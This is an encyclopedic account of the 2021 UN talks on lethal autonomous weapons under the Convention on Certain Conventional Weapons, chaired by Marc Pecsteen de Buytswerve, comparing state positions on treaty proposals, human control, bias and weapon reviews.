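# State positions in the 2021 UN talks on autonomous weapons chaired by Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve

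## The forum and the pandemic delays, 2019 to July 2021

In 2021 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty, met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve chaired the talks. They were meant to produce a set of recommendations acceptable to every state for the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference that December, but the states never agreed on one. By the time Pecsteen took over, the pandemic and a dispute about online meetings had already taken up more than half of the two years set aside for the work.

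The definition above is a working one. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by the Belgian foreign ministry official Schelstraete, gives much the same wording and calls it simplified. States had not agreed on a definition, and in 2020 they still disagreed about whether they needed one, according to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They also disputed the official name of the subject, "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Germany and Ireland, among others, held that lethality depends on how a military uses a system and is not a property of the system.

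### The convention and the consensus rule

The CCW, which dates from 1980, contains general provisions, while its five protocols set the rules on particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In *Multilateral regulation of inhumane weapons and other conventional weapons of humanitarian concern*, also from the SIPRI Yearbook, Davis and Maletta count 125 states parties at the end of 2021. Each party must accept at least two of the protocols and may decline the rest, so a new protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.

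To add a sixth protocol to the CCW, states first agree on a mandate, which sets what a body may discuss or negotiate and for how long. They then negotiate and adopt the protocol, and each government decides whether to ratify it. The December 2021 Review Conference could have agreed on a mandate. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for a treaty, described the conference as the moment for states to approve a negotiating mandate or leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. The conference's provisional agenda, annexed to the United Nations' *Final report of the Preparatory Committee* (2021), included an item on proposals for additional protocols.

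States discussed autonomous weapons informally under the CCW from 2014 until the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE, or "the Group") took over in 2017. Despite its name, the Group is open to all CCW states, observer states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, published in an earlier edition of the same yearbook. The Group discusses the subject and writes a report with recommendations, but the annual meeting of CCW states or the Review Conference makes the decisions.

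The practice at both levels is consensus, which means that a decision passes only if no state objects. A single government can therefore keep a recommendation out of the Group's report, and it can object again when the parties as a whole take up the matter. At the November 2019 annual meeting, for example, many states wanted incendiary weapons back on the agenda. The attempt failed although only two countries opposed it in public, according to Ray Acheson's *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (2019). Acheson writes for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which wants autonomous weapons banned. The official report of the meeting confirms the disagreement but gives neither names nor numbers. One advantage of consensus is that any text that passes has the assent of the military powers whose weapons it concerns.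 Davis and Maletta are more critical of the rule, which they say a small number of states have used to veto or stall attempts to strengthen the treaty.

### What states agreed in 2019

Most of the argument in the Group is about international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. Three of its rules come up constantly. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians.

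The November 2019 meeting endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019) reproduces in an annex. The first affirms that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones. Under the second, humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Others call for legal review of new weapons, safeguards against hacking and acquisition by terrorist groups, and risk assessment during design and testing. Others warn against attributing human qualities to the technology or hampering its peaceful uses. The last calls the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons an appropriate framework for the subject.

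Ten of the 11 principles came from a list the Group drew up in 2018. The added principle, which Schelstraete credits to Belgium, concerns "human–machine interaction", meaning the ways people direct, supervise or limit a weapon, from design through to use. This interaction should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with the law, but the principle does not specify how much interaction the law requires. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record that the Group had already dropped "human control", the term most states preferred, as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the insistence of the United States. Human Rights Watch objected that the principles restate existing law and contain no clear plan for implementing policy measures. That is a fair description of the text, which states adopted "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

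The same meeting gave the Group its mandate for 2020 and 2021. Using the guiding principles and its own earlier conclusions as a basis, the Group was to look for recommendations that every state could accept on the "normative and operational framework", meaning the rules that apply to autonomous weapons and the ways militaries put them into practice. The mandate covered the "development" of parts of this framework as well as their clarification. The wording was deliberately broad, so a state that wanted a treaty could read "development" as new law, while a state that opposed one could read it as better guidance for soldiers. The mandate did not authorise negotiations. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the parties could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument.

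Russia opposed even the word "development", arguing that the Group had no right to change its own mandate and that the question should wait for the 2021 Review Conference, but the parties eventually included it. Almost all states wanted 30 days of meetings over the two years. Russia alone opposed this, citing the CCW's poor finances, and proposed 20. The compromise was 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021. Acheson complained that delegates had settled the final report behind closed doors, without observers or interpreters, so there is little public record of how they reached the compromise.

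The parties named a chair for 2020 only and left the choice of the 2021 chair, and the exact number of meeting days, to the annual meeting of November 2020.

### The lost sessions of 2020

The Group was due to meet on 22–26 June and 10–14 August 2020 under Jānis Kārkliņš, a Latvian ambassador. Covid-19 prevented the June session, and Kārkliņš asked instead for written comments on the guiding principles by 1 August, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Twenty-six states responded, as did the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, and several civil society organisations. Kārkliņš used the replies to write a paper on points of agreement. The August session was postponed to September, and Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, the chair in 2019, replaced Kārkliņš before it opened.

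Meanwhile, states were arguing about whether to meet online. Most, including France and the United States, favoured online or hybrid sessions and stressed the need for flexibility. Critics, including Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela, pointed out that not all delegations had the necessary technology and that time differences would put some at a disadvantage. Russia went furthest and wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person.

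Bruun suggests that some states, "Russia in particular", may have exploited this argument over formalities to halt the process. The suspicion is reasonable, given that Russia resisted extra days and a wider mandate in 2019, but Bruun cites no direct evidence of intent. States' positions on meeting format also did not match their positions on substance. Pakistan and Venezuela both wanted new law on autonomous weapons and had no obvious interest in delay. Complaints about unequal access also predated the pandemic. In 2019 France had objected to informal sessions without interpretation, arguing that they kept some delegations from taking part on equal terms.

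The Group eventually met in hybrid form on 21–25 September 2020. Distancing rules limited each delegation to one person in the room, and for the first time at a CCW meeting others could join remotely, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020). Human Rights Watch counted delegates from 56 states parties. In its opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States urged delegates to let the task set in 2019 guide all their discussions. Russia stayed away for the first time since the Group was created, and Just Security's *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons* found no public explanation for the absence. Bruun cautions against assuming that Russia shared any common ground that emerged among the states present.

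Russia later maintained that the September meeting had "no official status" because of its hybrid format. If Russia was right, the Group had not formally met in 2020, and nobody could use the week's discussions as a basis for the recommendations due in 2021.

A second session, planned for 2–6 November, and the annual meeting due the following week did not take place. Bruun attributes the loss of the Group's session to health restrictions in Geneva, and the UN's Preparatory Committee report gives the pandemic as the reason the annual meeting could not be held. Human Rights Watch accepts that the pandemic disrupted the talks but adds that disagreement over Russia's claim contributed to the last-minute postponement of the annual meeting. The Russian paper it cites for the claim dates from April 2021, five months later, so the only evidence that the dispute affected the November meeting is Human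 Rights Watch's own statement.

The Group now had a mandate until the end of 2021 but no chair or timetable for the year. The parties resolved this in writing in April 2021, adopting a package of "technical decisions" by silence procedure, under which a text takes effect unless a state objects before a deadline. The package confirmed 13–17 December for the Review Conference and moved its preparatory meeting from August to 6–8 September. Human Rights Watch dates the agreement on a programme of work and on office holders to the same month. Russia did not object to the package, and set out its view of the 2020 meetings in a separate paper of 13 April.

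### Pecsteen's role and the 2021 calendar

Pecsteen sent states his first letter as chair on 26 April 2021, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In 2020, Belgium had signed a joint paper with Austria, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. All of those eight except Germany made another joint submission in 2021. Belgium, which now held the chair, did not join them, and Germany wrote with France.

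The chair of the Group has a good deal of influence over procedure, but the Group takes no votes, and a chair's draft has no standing until every state accepts it. The chair proposes the programme of work, puts questions to delegations, invites written contributions, consults governments between sessions and may draft texts. In 2019 Gjorgjinski used this latitude to add three informal days to the seven official ones. In 2020 he suggested separate legal, technological and military work streams, but none of them started that year. Pecsteen's main tool from August onwards would be a paper of possible consensus recommendations, an effort that Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) opens by welcoming. Even a summary in the chair's own name could cause trouble. Gjorgjinski's summary of the September 2020 session came out on 19 April 2021,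 and the list of working papers kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes a Russian submission on its status.

Pecsteen's first formal session, planned for 28 June to 5 July, was postponed, and Reaching Critical Will has given two explanations. Its calendar notice, *Meeting of the GGE on LAWS*, attributes the postponement to continuing Covid-19 restrictions. Acheson (2021), in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*, blames Russia, which had refused for a year to permit any meeting that was not fully in person. The two explanations are compatible, because health rules prevented a normal session in Geneva and Russia's position ruled out a hybrid one. However, Acheson opposes Russia's position, and the notice does not mention Russia.

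Pecsteen convened an informal online exchange from 28 June to 2 July, for a few hours each day. Participants discussed more than two dozen written proposals that governments and other organisations had submitted since the spring, and states could question one another. Because the meeting was informal, it could not adopt anything. By July, the Group had not held a formal session in 2021.

The Group's remaining sessions went ahead in Geneva on 3–13 August, 24 September–1 October and 2–8 December. They totalled 20 working days, the most the parties had allowed for in 2019. Bruun notes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that the Group had never had so many in one year. An earlier timetable had the autumn session starting on 27 September, and the six working days lost in June and July seem to have been moved to 24 September and the December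 session. Other CCW meetings took up the two working days between the Group's scheduled finish and the opening of the Review Conference on 13 December.

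## What each group of states wanted in mid-2021

Governments sent Pecsteen most of their proposals between April and June 2021, and several added to them in September. They disagreed most about the legal form of any outcome. A large group wanted a legally binding instrument, either a separate treaty or a new CCW protocol. France and Germany drafted a set of shared commitments and left their legal status open. The United States, Russia, India and several US allies wanted no new treaty, but they had different reasons and offered different alternatives.

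States disagreed less about the content of the rules than about whether to put them in a treaty. Many states on both sides of the treaty question were moving towards a "two-tier approach", which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Article 36's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* (2021) describes this as "a major political achievement". Article 36 campaigns for a treaty and had reason to emphasise progress, but Bruun also records growing support for the approach in 2021. States had not agreed which weapons to ban and which to regulate.

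### States that wanted a treaty

Brazil, Chile and Mexico submitted a joint outline of a framework "conducive to a legally binding instrument". Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022), a later version that Brazil did not sign, says the three states formally introduced the outline on 5 August. In September Brazil told the Group on behalf of all three that specific rules would "shed light over the grey areas" in applying IHL. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, transcribes the statement.

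A second alliance began with a joint paper in June from Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine had joined by September, when the alliance called itself the Group of 10 and asked for a new CCW protocol. Nigeria, Guatemala and Kazakhstan brought it to 13 members by the end of the year. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), also by the Harvard clinic, found several of these early-summer papers from the treaty side stronger and more specific than the proposals of September 2020.

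Austria wanted binding rules that would separate what states considered unacceptable from what they would accept "within agreed limits" (quoted in Human Rights Watch 2021). In a joint September paper on ethics, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand distinguished between whether a military can lawfully use a weapon and whether it should use it at all. They called for "positive and negative obligations", meaning things states must do and things they must not do.

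The Non-Aligned Movement, for which Venezuela spoke, asked for a legally binding instrument to deal with both humanitarian and security problems. Human Rights Watch quotes the movement's call for regulations to ensure "meaningful human control" but gives no detailed list of the weapons the movement would ban. The phrase is popular with treaty supporters but has no agreed definition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) strengthened the case for new law on 12 May 2021 by recommending binding rules. The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting and interpreting international humanitarian law (IHL), and it had followed the discussions from the start without asking for a treaty. It now wanted states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the others. One restriction would limit them to targets that are military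 by nature, such as tanks, and not buildings that become targets because soldiers are using them.

The six states that wrote in June also proposed a ban on weapons that target people, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the informal discussions* (2021) specifically praised this proposal. The timing suggests that the ICRC influenced the six states. However, Stop Killer Robots was proposing much the same ban, so the idea could have come from either organization.

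The table compares the bans each group wanted. The first three rows follow Human Rights Watch's summary of the September session, and the last follows the text France and Germany submitted.

| Proposal | Weapons to ban |
|---|---|
| Group of 10 | Fully autonomous weapons; autonomous weapons that target people; autonomous weapons that are not predictable, reliable, explainable or open to oversight |
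| Brazil, Chile and Mexico | Weapons that make life-and-death decisions, lack human control, leave nobody responsible, or are too complex for a person to understand or explain |
| ICRC | Weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict or explain; autonomous weapons that target people |
| France and Germany | Lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human chain of command and control" |

A ban on targeting people would change the law most. International humanitarian law generally allows attacks on enemy combatants who are not wounded or surrendering, so such a ban would probably be new law. Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported the ICRC's limits on targets. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that these limits were legally workable, according to Bruun.

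### France and Germany

France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) applies the two-tier approach without mentioning a treaty or protocol. CCW states would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use the weapons in the last row of the table, and each would take the necessary domestic measures.

The words "completely outside" make this a narrow ban. For example, a commander might send out a weapon with orders to attack a certain type of vehicle within a certain area for two hours. The weapon may choose each vehicle without further human action, but it is still within the chain of command, so France and Germany would regulate it rather than ban it. A military seems to have little reason to want a weapon it could not command, so most states would have given up little by accepting the ban.

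The second tier has more demanding rules. Humans would have to understand how the system works, check its reliability, and set its objective, target types and limits in time and space. They would also have to "exercise their judgement with regard to compliance with IHL". The proposal also lists national measures, including operator training, human approval for any substantial change to the mission, investigation of alleged violations and, where technically feasible, a way to switch the weapon off. A committee of technical experts, which the two governments first proposed in 2017, would monitor new developments.

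France and Germany wrote of commitments and agreement among the parties but did not mention ratification, so they probably wanted a political outcome. Governments could still have used the text later as a basis for a treaty. Bruun places France among the states that warned, to varying degrees, against premature regulation.

### States opposed to a new treaty

The United States had set out its main arguments in September 2020. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* it said it had "not been persuaded that a new treaty is necessary", because existing IHL was "robust and coherent". It also worried that negotiators would base rules on technology that would soon be obsolete. In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), from the same session, it argued that greater autonomy can make weapons more precise and reduce civilian casualties, and suggested that the Group develop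 examples of good practice.

During 2021 this preference turned into a proposal for a non-binding code of conduct. Human Rights Watch was already warning against such a code in the autumn. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reports that a US official told delegates on 2 December that it offered the best way forward. The United States wanted the parties to spend the next two years considering it. The idea received little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021), though Human Rights Watch opposed it.

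Russia's 2021 paper maintains that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for them. Russia opposed both a treaty and a moratorium, and considered it "premature" even to discuss negotiating rules of conduct. It wanted the Group to analyse existing law instead, and on 29 September it said it could support a manual or a compendium. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* incorrectly reports that Russia and the United States both advocated a code of conduct. Both rejected a treaty, but the code was the US alternative, and Russia's paper had ruled it out for the time being.

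Russia said it was committed to "human control", provided that each state could decide how to exercise it. It dismissed the concept of "meaningful human control", saying it had little relevance to law and would politicise the talks.

India opposed negotiations on a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. *Convergence against killer robots* (Acheson, 2021) reports that India also warned delegates against "demonising" technology. Israel called a negotiating mandate a "radical path". Palestine replied that states had deliberated for years and could not extend the discussions indefinitely.

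Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper that started from four topics for further work suggested by Chile, a treaty supporter. South Korea joined the same five in a working paper listed by UNODA, and in 2022 the six proposed non-binding principles and good practices. Bruun lists all six except Canada, along with Israel and Turkey, among the states that warned against premature regulation. Broadly, they thought clarifying existing law and agreeing on good practice would be enough.

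### Whether existing law requires human judgement

Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that complying with IHL requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. Proportionality is the clearest case, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit and a small change in the facts can change the answer. Distinction raises a similar problem, because soldiers who surrender are no longer lawful targets. The Group of 10 argued that recognising surrender from body language requires cultural understanding that biometric data would not capture.

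France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks may improve compliance. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States said that IHL does not require "human control" as such. On this view, the test is whether the use of a weapon respects distinction, proportionality and precaution. Russia added that machines can remove errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

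These four states have the better case on the wording of existing law, since Brazil, Chile and Mexico themselves observed that meaningful human control does not appear in it. But the treaties were written when only people could make such decisions, so the omission does not show that machines may make them.

The two positions are also closer than they look. A commander can judge proportionality before launch and leave the weapon to carry out a limited task, which is roughly what France and Germany proposed. It is harder to say how long that judgement stays valid as conditions on the ground change. Even Russia accepted that limits on targets, duration and area could make weapons more predictable and so promote compliance.

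The claim that autonomy improves compliance has weaker evidence behind it. Precision helps a weapon hit the chosen target, but does not show that the choice was lawful. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 4* accuses the sceptics of inconsistency for saying that autonomous weapons did not yet exist and so had no known risks, while being sure of the benefits. The criticism applies less well to Russia, whose paper attributes the benefits to highly autonomous systems that already exist.

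Even if states agreed on the legal question, they could still disagree about whether to have a treaty. Human Rights Watch points out that states banned blinding lasers in 1995 despite disagreeing about whether existing law already prohibited them. Some arguments for a treaty also do not depend on IHL. Pakistan feared that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers, and IHL does not regulate the decision to go to war.

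### Portugal's compendium

Portugal proposed that states compile a non-binding compendium of the existing international humanitarian law relevant to autonomous weapons. Its model was the Montreux Document, which does the same for private military and security companies. Portugal said the compendium would not prejudice a later treaty, but Human Rights Watch reported that several opponents of a treaty took up the idea as a way forward. The United Kingdom spoke in favour of it in December.

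Austria objected that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called it a "distraction". Palestine and the Philippines later raised the concern that a compendium would imply that existing law was sufficient. States also disagreed about whether IHL requires human judgement, so a compendium adopted by consensus would have had to leave out the point on which they most needed clarity.

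### How many states wanted a treaty

Acheson named 23 states that called for a treaty in the first week of August. Human Rights Watch counted "at least 20" in September, besides the Non-Aligned Movement. The lists differ partly because they cover different meetings and partly because Acheson and Human Rights Watch had to interpret what delegates said. Luxembourg, for example, appears in Human Rights Watch's references only as a co-author of the seven-state ethics paper, and Acheson does not list it.

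Human Rights Watch writes in its introduction that "most CCW states parties" called for a new instrument, but later limits this to most of those that expressed a view. Stop Killer Robots said that papers combining bans with positive obligations came from a majority of the parties. The lists kept by UNODA and Reaching Critical Will name about 35 individual states that wrote papers in 2021, out of 125 parties, so a majority is possible only if the members of blocs are counted too.

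China's position is uncertain. Acheson and Bruun both list it as a treaty supporter, while Human Rights Watch says it took no clear position on whether existing IHL is adequate. Both accounts may be right, since a state could favour a treaty without taking a position on existing law. The sources disagree more directly about Switzerland. Acheson includes it among the states calling for negotiations, but Bruun describes it as not supporting a legally binding instrument. Bruun's account fits better with Switzerland's doubts about the ICRC's proposed limits.

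Counting states by bloc can be misleading because members sometimes disagree with their bloc's position. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which asked for a treaty in a joint paper, but India opposed one in its own name. Under the consensus rule, its objection alone was enough to stop a negotiating mandate.

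## Disputes over the chair's drafts, August to October 2021

Pecsteen circulated his paper of possible consensus recommendations halfway through the August session, and delegations spent the second week on it. Reaching Critical Will lists versions dated 6 and 9 August, a set of guiding questions dated 12 August, and a revision dated 20 September, four days before the autumn session opened. An addendum on ethics followed on 29 September.

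### What Pecsteen proposed

Pecsteen adopted the two-tier approach. According to Bruun, he suggested that states prohibit "fully autonomous" weapons as inherently unlawful and regulate "partially autonomous" weapons, which may be lawful. His August draft, as quoted by Article 36, described fully autonomous weapons as systems "designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control". For other autonomous weapons, he set out measures to preserve human control, along with risk mitigation and legal reviews.

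Pecsteen left the legal form open. Richard Moyes, managing director of Article 36, said in a podcast that the September revision was "completely ambiguous" about whether it described a legal or a political instrument, though parts of it read to him more like a political one. Clearer wording would have lost Pecsteen the support of either the treaty's supporters or its opponents, and he needed both for consensus.

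The revision seems to have left the core of the paper unchanged. Article 36 criticised the September version for its definition of "fully autonomous" and for omitting a ban on weapons that target people, both of which it had also criticised in August. The clearest addition is the ethics addendum, probably a response to delegations such as Panama, which wanted ethical considerations at "the heart" of any framework, and to the joint ethics paper by Austria and six other states. The United States, by contrast, told the Group on 1 October that autonomous weapons could sometimes improve ethical standards, because they may be more accurate and keep soldiers out of danger.

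Moyes said that delegations attacked the paper "from all directions". Some worried that Pecsteen was exceeding his mandate. According to Acheson (2021), in *Disrupting denialism*, others wanted a report that did little more than repeat the 11 guiding principles. But Acheson found that most delegations engaged seriously with the draft. The talks on the last day of the August session were mostly informal, and there is no webcast of them. Acheson describes them as largely "bickering over process".

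### "Fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons

Pecsteen's distinction followed a proposal by France and Germany. The French government's Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body, had made a similar distinction in April in its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021). The committee reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for weapons that can change their own rules of operation and so may depart from the limits set for them. It called weapons that automate important decisions but remain under human control "partially autonomous". A committee member argued on the defence website War on the Rocks that fully autonomous weapons were ethically unacceptable and that partially autonomous ones could be acceptable under certain conditions.

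France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), in circulation by August, gives fuller definitions. A fully autonomous lethal weapon can act without any human supervision or dependence on a chain of command, by setting its own objectives or by changing its programme or mission without human validation. A partially autonomous weapon can identify, classify and engage targets itself, but only within "a specific framework of action" assigned by commanders. France argued that fully autonomous weapons could not give lasting assurance of complying with IHL and would contradict the guiding principles on human responsibility. It expected partially autonomous weapons to bring important operational benefits.

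Moyes objected that nobody would build a weapon to operate outside all human command. Switching a weapon on is already a form of control, so Pecsteen's definition seemed to cover only machines that start operating before anyone decides to use them. The definition also permits a weapon within a military chain of command whose user cannot understand it and so cannot predict its effects. Moyes proposed instead that the user should be able to understand the weapon, rely on it, and limit where and for how long it operates, because commanders need all of this to judge whether a particular attack is legal.

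His objection is stronger against Pecsteen's short wording than against the French definition. One can imagine a weapon that gives itself a new mission after a commander activates it. Elizabeth Minor, Moyes's colleague at Article 36, included systems that "can set their own goals" among the useful candidates for a ban. Moyes, however, suspected that some governments hoped to ban something that would never exist and present the ban as an achievement. He had a stake in the phrase, since campaigners had long used "fully autonomous weapons" for a much wider category. Human Rights Watch, for example, applies it to any weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control.

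Several governments also doubted that they could write workable rules around levels of autonomy. Chile thought the Group could leave the question of characteristics until treaty negotiations began. By late September a majority, including Austria, Ireland, Palestine, South Korea and the United States, preferred to regulate autonomous weapons according to how militaries use them. A weapon with the same level of autonomy might be lawful against warships on the open sea but unlawful in a harbour full of ferries. This approach suited both sides of the treaty question, because the United States could treat it as an application of existing law and Austria could use it as the basis for new limits. France kept its distinction and was still recommending it three years later (France 2024).

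### The words "lethal" and "human control"

India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the Group's subject. The majority, in which Bruun includes Austria, Bulgaria, Portugal, Switzerland and the Group of 10, wanted to discuss autonomous weapons in general. They pointed out that a weapon can violate IHL without killing anyone. A drone that destroys a town's water pumps would be an example.

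Article 36 regards insistence on the full phrase from the mandate as a way of slowing the talks. Another, simpler explanation is that a narrower subject leaves more weapons outside any future rules. France's paper expressly excluded "non-lethal" systems, so on this point it was closer to India, Israel and Russia than to most of its European partners. The outline Germany wrote with France also refers throughout to lethal systems, despite Germany's earlier doubts about the word.

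States had disagreed over the term "human control" since at least 2019. Most considered it the right standard for the human role in using force. Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that opposed it, and the Group could not adopt it. The alternatives were "judgement" and "involvement". The choice could matter in practice, because "control" may suggest that someone can supervise or stop a weapon during an attack, while a commander can finish exercising judgement before launch.

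France and Germany used both "control" and "judgement". They asked for "appropriate/sufficient human control" over the whole life of a weapon, and for human judgement about IHL in each attack. Commanders and operators would have to understand a weapon well enough to predict its behaviour beforehand and explain it afterwards. Human Rights Watch (2021) found that by September 2020 many states had already identified many of the same elements of human control, including predictability, reliability and limits on time and area. But they could not agree which measures IHL requires while a weapon is in use, although Pecsteen had offered concrete proposals. A November 2024 draft, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, combined the rival terms as "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

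### Weapons that target people

Pecsteen did not include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although the ICRC had recommended one in May and Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported it. Besides citing the difficulty of recognising surrender, supporters argued that a machine that kills people because they match a sensor profile treats them as data points and violates their dignity, even if it never makes mistakes. Human Rights Watch cites the scholar Peter Asaro, who argues that respect for dignity requires whoever decides to kill to understand the value of a life and to conclude, after reflection, that taking it is justified.

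France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether the ICRC's limits were legally feasible. Bruun does not give their reasons, but one difficulty would be deciding whether a ban on targeting people covers a weapon that aims at a vehicle and kills the crew. Such problems would call for careful drafting but would not by themselves rule out a ban.

Moyes, who supported the ban, admitted that it was "not as strongly embedded in the conversation yet" as it needed to be. The ICRC's limits, however, were close to existing military practice. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns that constraints on targets and locations are loosening. If so, militaries probably had less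 to give up in 2021 than they do now.

A related disagreement concerned human rights law. At least 10 states told the Group that it applies to autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Sri Lanka said the law applies because governments could use the weapons outside armed conflict, where IHL does not apply. Police, for example, could use them against people. The Group did not agree to add human rights law to the recommendations and kept focusing on IHL.

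### Algorithmic bias and weapon reviews

In his August paper, Pecsteen warned that the data used to program weapons "can perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias", and that this had implications for compliance with international law. Acheson lists 13 states that supported the passage: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland and Venezuela. The ICRC also supported it.

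India, Russia and the United States wanted the text on bias removed, arguing that the Group had too little information and needed to discuss the matter further. India added that correct programming could "remove any biases". Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom took a middle position. They accepted that bias might be a concern in some circumstances and asked for more cautious wording.

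Panama replied that these harms were not theoretical, and New Zealand pointed to biased algorithms in civilian life. Palestine asked whether the governments that wanted more studies would stop developing autonomous weapons until the studies were ready. Even France, which itself wanted softer wording, complained that Russia kept saying the Group had not discussed matters enough while opposing new mechanisms that would bring in the missing information. France and Germany had proposed a panel of technical experts for this purpose, but Moyes thought a panel would sideline many of the experts already in the room.

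Supporters of the passage had the better argument. Pecsteen had written only that data sets "can" spread bias, and the evidence from policing and biometrics is enough to support that. Social bias has little effect on a weapon that recognises the radar signal of an air-defence battery, but it could affect who is killed if a weapon identifies fighters by their appearance or movements. Much of the concern about bias would therefore disappear if states banned weapons that target people.

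Delegations disagreed less about weapon reviews, in which a government checks whether international law would prohibit a new weapon before its forces use it. Most delegations supported a recommendation on reviews, and the Group agreed that autonomous weapons are particularly difficult to review and that states would benefit from sharing good practice. Delegations differed on how far international standards should govern the process. India told the Group on 30 September that Pecsteen's paper was too prescriptive and that reviews were a national matter. France wanted governments to repeat reviews throughout a weapon's life, which makes sense for software that changes after the first review.

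Moyes had the opposite complaint to India's. He thought the paper contained far more about reducing risks than about what the risks were, and that Pecsteen had included much of the material on reviews to satisfy the United Kingdom. He estimated that Pecsteen could have halved the text without losing any meaning. Some of the repetition was probably unavoidable, since governments could most easily agree on passages describing what they already did.

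### How three proposals would treat the same drone

A hypothetical drone searches a set area for an hour and attacks whatever matches a sensor profile. A commander chooses the area, the hour and the profile, but nobody approves the individual attacks. The profile describes military vehicles in one version and people carrying weapons in the other. The table shows how three of the proposals would probably apply to each version.

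| Proposal | Drone that targets vehicles | Drone that targets people |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | Regulated | Regulated |
| Group of 10 | Regulated if people can predict, oversee and explain what it does; otherwise banned | Banned |
| United States | Left to existing law | Left to existing law |

France and Germany would not ban either version, because the drone stays within the chain of command. Their conditions for using it are harder to meet when the targets are people, since a fighter may surrender 40 minutes after launch. If the drone could extend its own search area or rewrite its profile without human approval, it would come close to the French definition of a fully autonomous weapon, and the ban might apply.

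Whether the Group of 10 would allow autonomous weapons that target vehicles depends on how strictly it would apply its tests of predictability, oversight and explainability. A drone that recognises one model of tank in an empty desert, with an operator watching, would probably pass. The same drone might fail if nobody could follow what it was doing or call it back. A version that targets people would be illegal however well it worked. A later draft treaty, which most members of the group helped to write, would require states to regulate the weapons it does not ban so that "meaningful human control is retained", according to the Philippine News Agency.

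In a 2024 submission, the United States maintained that IHL already supplies the necessary prohibitions and regulations. It would ask whether this particular use respects distinction, proportionality and precaution. Attacking tanks in the desert could be lawful, but attacking trucks in a town could be unlawful if civilian trucks match the profile. Under the same test, a profile of people carrying weapons could also match a hunter or a police officer, so a commander would struggle to justify using the drone almost anywhere civilians might be. The US approach could therefore rule out many of the same attacks as the other two, but each military would decide for itself.

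### Where views had moved together

By October most states were working within the two-tier approach. Moyes traced this shift to the informal exchange in June, when several joint papers turned out to have the same structure, in *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems* (2021). He placed India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States outside the two-tier approach. Bruun was somewhat more optimistic and saw consensus emerging on regulating autonomous weapons according to their use, and on prohibiting those that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Governments that opposed new law could easily accept such a prohibition, because using these weapons is already illegal.

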